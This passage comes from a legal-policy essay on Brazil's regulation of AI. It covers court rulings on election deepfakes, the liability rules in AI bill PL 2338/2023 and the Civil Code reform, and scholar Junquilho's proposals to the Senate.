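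The courts did not agree on what the ban covered, so the same video could be legal in one state and illegal in another. Some rulings allowed deepfakes as long as they didn't spread disinformation or explicitly ask people to vote for or against someone. Others prohibited every deepfake, even before the official campaign. In other cases, judges considered how far the content distorted the facts and were more lenient towards obvious satire.

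In about a quarter of the cases, the courts decided that the content was not electoral. One case involved Tabata Amaral, who was preparing to run for mayor of São Paulo and had posted a scene from the film *Barbie* with the sitting mayor's face in place of Ryan Gosling's. In another, a councillor in Mato Grosso do Sul had used an AI voice to mock the potholes in his town. The court there added that turning text into speech was not enough to make a deepfake.

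When the content had circulated on messaging apps such as WhatsApp, its potential to go viral was crucial. A fake video in a small family group may reach very few voters, but a court can't easily tell how far people will forward it.

This is good evidence that judges disagreed, but it doesn't reliably show how many deepfakes voters saw. Almost all the content dated from before the official campaign began on 16 August, and only two cases came from the campaign. The search also picked up rulings in which deepfakes were a side issue. In one from Pernambuco, a party complained of a deepfake, but the court ruled only on the hashtags in the post. The study therefore can't confirm Junquilho's 2023 warning that AI would create "gigantic" challenges for the 2024 elections.

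The TSE's experience supports her argument about enforcement. Its rules also oblige platforms to assess their impact on elections and act against false content, but Caballero and colleagues saw strong signs that the court lacked the penalties and procedures to make platforms comply, and called for audits and continuous monitoring. Since the TSE already had authority over elections, its difficulties suggest that a new AI regulator would need staff and technical tools as well as a legal mandate.

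Fake nude images of women candidates were a particular concern. Victims often struggle to prove who made the images, and the damage may be irreversible by the time a court decides. The study therefore recommends wider use of a procedure that requires platforms to act on a notice without waiting for a court order.

### Why an AI law would not be enough

In their chapter for Rosa and Araujo, Junquilho and Mendes treat deepfakes as part of the wider problem of platforms, because generative AI makes false content easy to produce and platforms then spread it on a large scale. Junquilho and Mendes want better detection tools and watermarks that are hard to remove, but they consider the speed of distribution as serious as the forgery.

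Speed matters most in elections, where a correction after the vote is of little use, and in other crises. Junquilho and Mendes cite a newspaper report that both campaigns in Argentina's 2023 presidential runoff used AI-generated images, which people viewed more than 30 million times. They argue that platforms should assess such risks in advance and have emergency procedures ready.

Chatbots create a different difficulty because they produce content themselves, while European law on content moderation was written for platforms that host what their users post. When Junquilho and her co-authors wrote, Brazil had no platform law. They thought its internet law gave companies little incentive to act quickly, because people could contest moderation decisions only in court.

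They conclude that Brazil needs laws on both platforms and AI, firm enforcement of the LGPD, and coordination with the electoral court and the competition authority. This is closer to Brant's position than Junquilho's testimony was, because they treat the general AI law as one of several laws that protect democracy. PL 2630/2020, the platform bill that Brant had also supported, was already in doubt when the chapter appeared.

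The IDP laboratory that Junquilho and Mendes coordinated in 2024 has continued this work. TSE's *Tema Eleitoral* lists a 2026 book from the laboratory, coordinated by Mendes and others, on digital platforms and the integrity of information in elections. Its subtitle refers to "co-regulation", in which the state and companies share the task of making and applying rules. This is close to the "regulated self-regulation" that Junquilho recommended in her thesis.

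## Who does she think should answer for harm caused by AI?

Junquilho thinks that everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle should answer for what they contributed to the harm it causes. She has said little beyond that. Her clearest statement is a suggestion she made to the Senate on 4 December 2025 about one clause of the Civil Code reform, PL 4/2025. She did not say whether victims should have to prove fault, or whether they could claim their whole loss from one company. The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, has its own liability rules, which the Senate changed substantially before passing the bill.

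### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system confuses a customer's records with those of someone with unpaid debts, so the bank refuses her a loan and she loses a deposit of 10,000 reais on a flat. The bank blames the software, and the software company blames the bank's data.

Under ordinary fault-based liability, the customer must prove that she suffered a loss, that the refusal caused it, and that the bank or the company was careless. If the law presumes fault, she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but a defendant can avoid liability by proving that it took proper care. Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay even if it took proper care.

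Under all three rules, the customer normally has to prove what caused the harm, which may be the hardest part with AI. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, argues that traditional theories of causation assume a fixed chain of events, while generative AI produces its output by probability. She suggests that courts could sometimes presume causation from how likely an activity was to produce that kind of harm. She also gives the example of a credit system that keeps refusing people of a particular ethnic origin. The total harm is serious, but a single applicant could hardly detect the pattern from her own refusal.

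Article 20 of the LGPD gives the customer a different remedy: she can ask for a review if the refusal was fully automated. A review might get her the loan, but it would not return her deposit, and the article does not specify that a human must carry it out.

### Liability in the two versions of the AI bill

Under the 2023 version of the bill, as the Senado Federal published it, the software company would have been the "supplier" and the bank the "operator", and both would have had to compensate for harm in full, however autonomous the system was. For high-risk systems, they would have been strictly liable, each "to the extent of its participation" in the harm. For other systems, the bill presumed fault and reversed the burden of proof. Credit rating was listed as a high-risk use, so the customer would not have had to prove that anyone was careless.

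Either company could still avoid liability by proving that it had not released, used or profited from the system, or that the harm was entirely due to the victim, a third party or an outside event. The bill made both companies answerable for the system, so the bank would have had a weak argument that the software company was a third party.

The Senate dropped this scheme. The text it passed in 2024, which Mulholland quotes, applies the Consumer Protection Code to consumer cases and the Civil Code to other cases. To decide which liability rule applies in a Civil Code case, the judge must consider how autonomous and risky the system is, and whether the parties already have their own liability regime. The judge must also reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage or the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. Companies that test AI in a regulatory sandbox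 remain liable for harm.

The result may be much the same for the bank's customer, because the Consumer Protection Code already makes companies, including banks, strictly liable for defective services. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects loses more from the change, because applicants are not consumers. Recruitment was on the 2023 high-risk list, so strict liability would have applied. Under the 2024 text, the applicant would depend on the Civil Code, which generally requires fault but makes exceptions for inherently risky activities. A judge could apply strict liability, but the applicant would not know before suing whether the judge would do so.

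The consumer group Idec (2024) had criticised an intermediate draft that allowed fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof. It argued that reversing the burden was not enough, because victims struggle even to detect harm from AI. It also considered the rule unconstitutional when applied to public bodies, which the Constitution makes strictly liable.

Lilian Cintra de Melo, the Ministry of Justice's secretary for digital rights, defended the final text at the December 2025 hearing. She said the federal government had contributed the liability rules because the two general codes protected victims better than a special regime for AI would. Mulholland considers the change a step backwards. She thinks the original rules gave companies a reason to assess and document risks in advance, while the new ones leave judges to work out the standards case by case.

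Cintra de Melo's argument is convincing for consumers, who are already protected by strict liability. Mulholland's is stronger for people like the job applicant, who now have only a list of factors for a judge to consider instead of a clear rule.

One of Mulholland's examples shows how courts decide AI cases without a special law. A professional announcer claimed that an advertisement had used his voice without permission, and the defendant said a commercial AI tool had generated the voice. The trial court accepted this defence, but in October 2024 the São Paulo Court of Justice overturned the judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. It held that using a commercial tool did not remove the user's duty of care. By the same reasoning, a bank could not escape liability simply by saying it had bought its credit system from someone else.

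### Her suggestion to the Senate

In her thesis, Junquilho called for a law that assigned responsibilities. She returned to the subject when the Senate committee on the Civil Code reform invited her to speak. The presiding senator introduced her as a member of the CNJ's working group on AI (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025).

Junquilho questioned article 2.027-AL, IV, which requires AI development to ensure that civil liability, with full compensation, falls on "a natural or legal person in a digital environment". Next to it on her slide, she wrote "life-cycle actors?" She told the senators that the article could fit better with the AI bill if it named these actors, so that each would be held fully responsible according to its contribution.

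This query is about wording and doesn't set out a full liability regime. But the gap is real, because "a person" could mean the bank, the software company or the employee who entered the data. With the actors named, the customer would know whom she could sue. Naming them would also fit Junquilho's 2023 request that the AI bill define developers, suppliers and deployers.

Her explanation does not make clear how the loss would be divided. "According to what it contributed" suggests that each company pays only for its share of the harm, while "fully" suggests that each is responsible for the whole loss. Suppose the bank caused 30 per cent of the harm and the software company 70 per cent. Under the first reading, the customer can claim 3,000 reais from the bank and must pursue the software company for the other 7,000. Under the second, the customer can claim all 10,000 from the bank, which then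 has to recover 7,000 from the software company. The difference matters most when the software company is bankrupt or abroad.

Junquilho was responding to Christina Aires Corrêa Lima, representing the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). Lima had described a court that adapts a general-purpose model and a law firm that uses a similar one to write petitions. She argued that tracing a fault back through every stage would create legal uncertainty and discourage innovation, so the law should limit liability along the chain. Junquilho's solution would spare companies from paying for other people's mistakes, but someone would still have to trace the fault through the chain, which was Lima's concern.

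Senators also heard a dispute over whether AI itself could be a party. Article 2.027-S lists robots and AI alongside people and companies as participants in a "digital legal situation". Osny da Silva Filho, a consumer protection director at the Ministry of Justice, warned that if robots and AI counted as persons, they might own property and be liable for harm. Flávio Tartuce, one of the reform's two general rapporteurs, replied that they would be entities without legal personality, like a condominium or a bankrupt's estate. The clause Junquilho questioned avoids part of this problem because it puts liability on a person or company.

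### Her other suggestions

Most of Junquilho's presentation was about making the reform fit with other laws. She noted that the reform's book on digital law sets out "foundations" for AI but no principles, and suggested that it follow the five parts of the AI bill. She then went through the book's three AI articles and made suggestions.

| Article | Proposed rule | Her suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.027-AL, I | AI must not discriminate | Prohibit only "unlawful or abusive" discrimination |
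| 2.027-AL, II | AI must be transparent, explainable, auditable and under human supervision | Link these duties to the system's risk and to what is technically feasible |
| 2.027-AL, sole paragraph | "Society" monitors AI that affects personality rights, such as the right to one's image | Give this task to the ANPD |
| 2.027-AM | People who deal with AI or suffer harm from it have a right to information about how it works and makes decisions | Use the wording of LGPD article 20, and allow for risk and technical feasibility |
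| 2.027-AN | AI images of living or dead people are legal with consent from the person or the heirs, and need a label | Coordinate with electoral and copyright rules, address fake nudes, and reconsider the heirs' role |

She supports the first change because some AI has to discriminate in the technical sense. A credit system is useless unless it distinguishes people who are likely to repay from those who aren't. But the new wording would need a definition of "abusive", because a seemingly neutral criterion, such as a postcode, can also put one group at a disadvantage. The Code could borrow the 2023 AI bill's definition of indirect discrimination.

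The change to transparency is riskier. Junquilho argued that it is sometimes technologically impossible to explain why a model reached a result. This is a good reason not to require an explanation in those cases, but a bank could use the exception to choose an opaque model and then refuse to explain its results. She did not say whether a high-risk system that nobody can explain should be allowed at all.

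Using the LGPD's wording could also remove some protection. Article 20 covers only fully automated decisions, while article 2.027-AM applies whenever an automated decision directly influences someone's access to rights or significantly affects their economic interests. A customer whose bank manager usually follows the software's advice might have a right to information under the reform but no right to a review under the LGPD. But article 2.027-AM doesn't give people a right to a review, as article 20 does, so the Code could keep both rights. At the hearing, Junquilho was more cautious than on her slide and suggested only "perhaps some adaptation" to article 20.

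Naming the ANPD makes sense because "society" has no staff and nobody can hold it to account. The Senate's AI bill already makes the ANPD the central supervisor, so the change would also keep the two texts consistent. But replacing "society" would remove a mention of public scrutiny that could be kept alongside the regulator's duty.

Volkswagen used AI to recreate the late singer Elis Regina in an advertisement, with her heirs' permission. Junquilho asked whether Regina would have liked it, and whether a right as personal as control over one's image should pass to heirs at all. She suggested that people might have to record their own wishes, as with organ donation. Laura Porto, who helped draft the digital book as its sub-rapporteur, replied that the proposal already allowed people to do this in a will. Heirs would decide only if the person had left no instructions, and they would have to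 respect the person's legacy. But Junquilho was considering a compulsory choice, which would matter for the many people who never make a will.

Junquilho also pointed out the lack of a rule on fake nude images, most of which target women. On elections, she cited the ban on deepfakes by Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which the reform's general permission for AI images could seem to contradict.

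### Should the Civil Code contain AI rules?

Junquilho wants overlapping laws to work together, which she calls "interoperability". Brazil already has the LGPD and a new law protecting children online, and Congress is considering other digital bills. She thought making laws compatible had become a bigger challenge than writing new ones. She admitted she was biased in favour of the AI bill, which she considered excellent. She made her suggestions in case the digital book survived, but did not argue that Brazil needed it.

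Its drafters did. Porto argued that the two texts serve different purposes, since the AI bill sets out how the technology is governed, while the Civil Code protects the person. Control over a dead person's image is a matter of personality rights, so it belongs in the Code, and the AI bill does not cover it. Porto added that the Code would provide only lasting principles and that specific laws would supply the details.

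Tartuce argued that people currently have no legal certainty about digital contracts, digital inheritance or liability for AI. Luis Felipe Salomão, who chaired the drafting commission, had similarly argued in a speech published by Migalhas (2025) that courts were already deciding such disputes without rules, so people could not predict the results.

This case is strongest for images and contracts, where the reform would fill gaps, and weaker for transparency and human supervision, which the AI bill already covers in more detail. Lima objected that a civil code is too rigid for such a fast-changing subject, and Silva Filho said that some of the reform's solutions had become outdated within a year. *Admirável Novo Livro de Direito Civil Digital*, by Sêco and Divino, also criticises how the reform's book on digital civil law fits into the Code.

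The drafters gave different accounts of how their text handles liability. Porto said that the reform had specific articles on liability for AI. Tartuce said that it had none, and that liability in digital matters would generally require fault, with strict liability as an exception. But under article 2.027-N, as quoted in Senado Federal hearing slides, all providers and users of the digital environment must answer "objectively", meaning regardless of fault, for harm they cause. The article includes the phrase "according to the provisions of this Code", which may limit strict liability to the cases that other articles specify. Silva Filho read the article more broadly and objected that it would make ordinary internet users strictly liable.

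This uncertainty supports Junquilho's concern about overlapping laws better than any example she gave. Because the AI bill refers non-consumer cases to the Civil Code, changing the Code would also change who pays under the bill. The rejected job applicant might have to prove fault under Tartuce's reading but not under Silva Filho's.

Her proposal could create more overlap, though. If the Code copied the AI bill's five parts, Congress would have to keep two sets of AI rules consistent whenever it amended either one. For this reason, Porto worried about adding more rules, although she welcomed further ones on personality rights. A short cross-reference to the AI law, which Junquilho suggested for transparency, would be easier to maintain.

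Timing also makes copying harder. Porto expected the Chamber to make significant changes to the AI bill and suggested that the senators discuss the subject again afterwards. The general report on the Civil Code reform was scheduled for 3 June 2026, according to the timetable in *Processo de Atualizacao do Codigo Civil* (2025) from IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute. The deputies had still not voted on the AI bill by that date, so the senators could not have known which final text the Code had to match.
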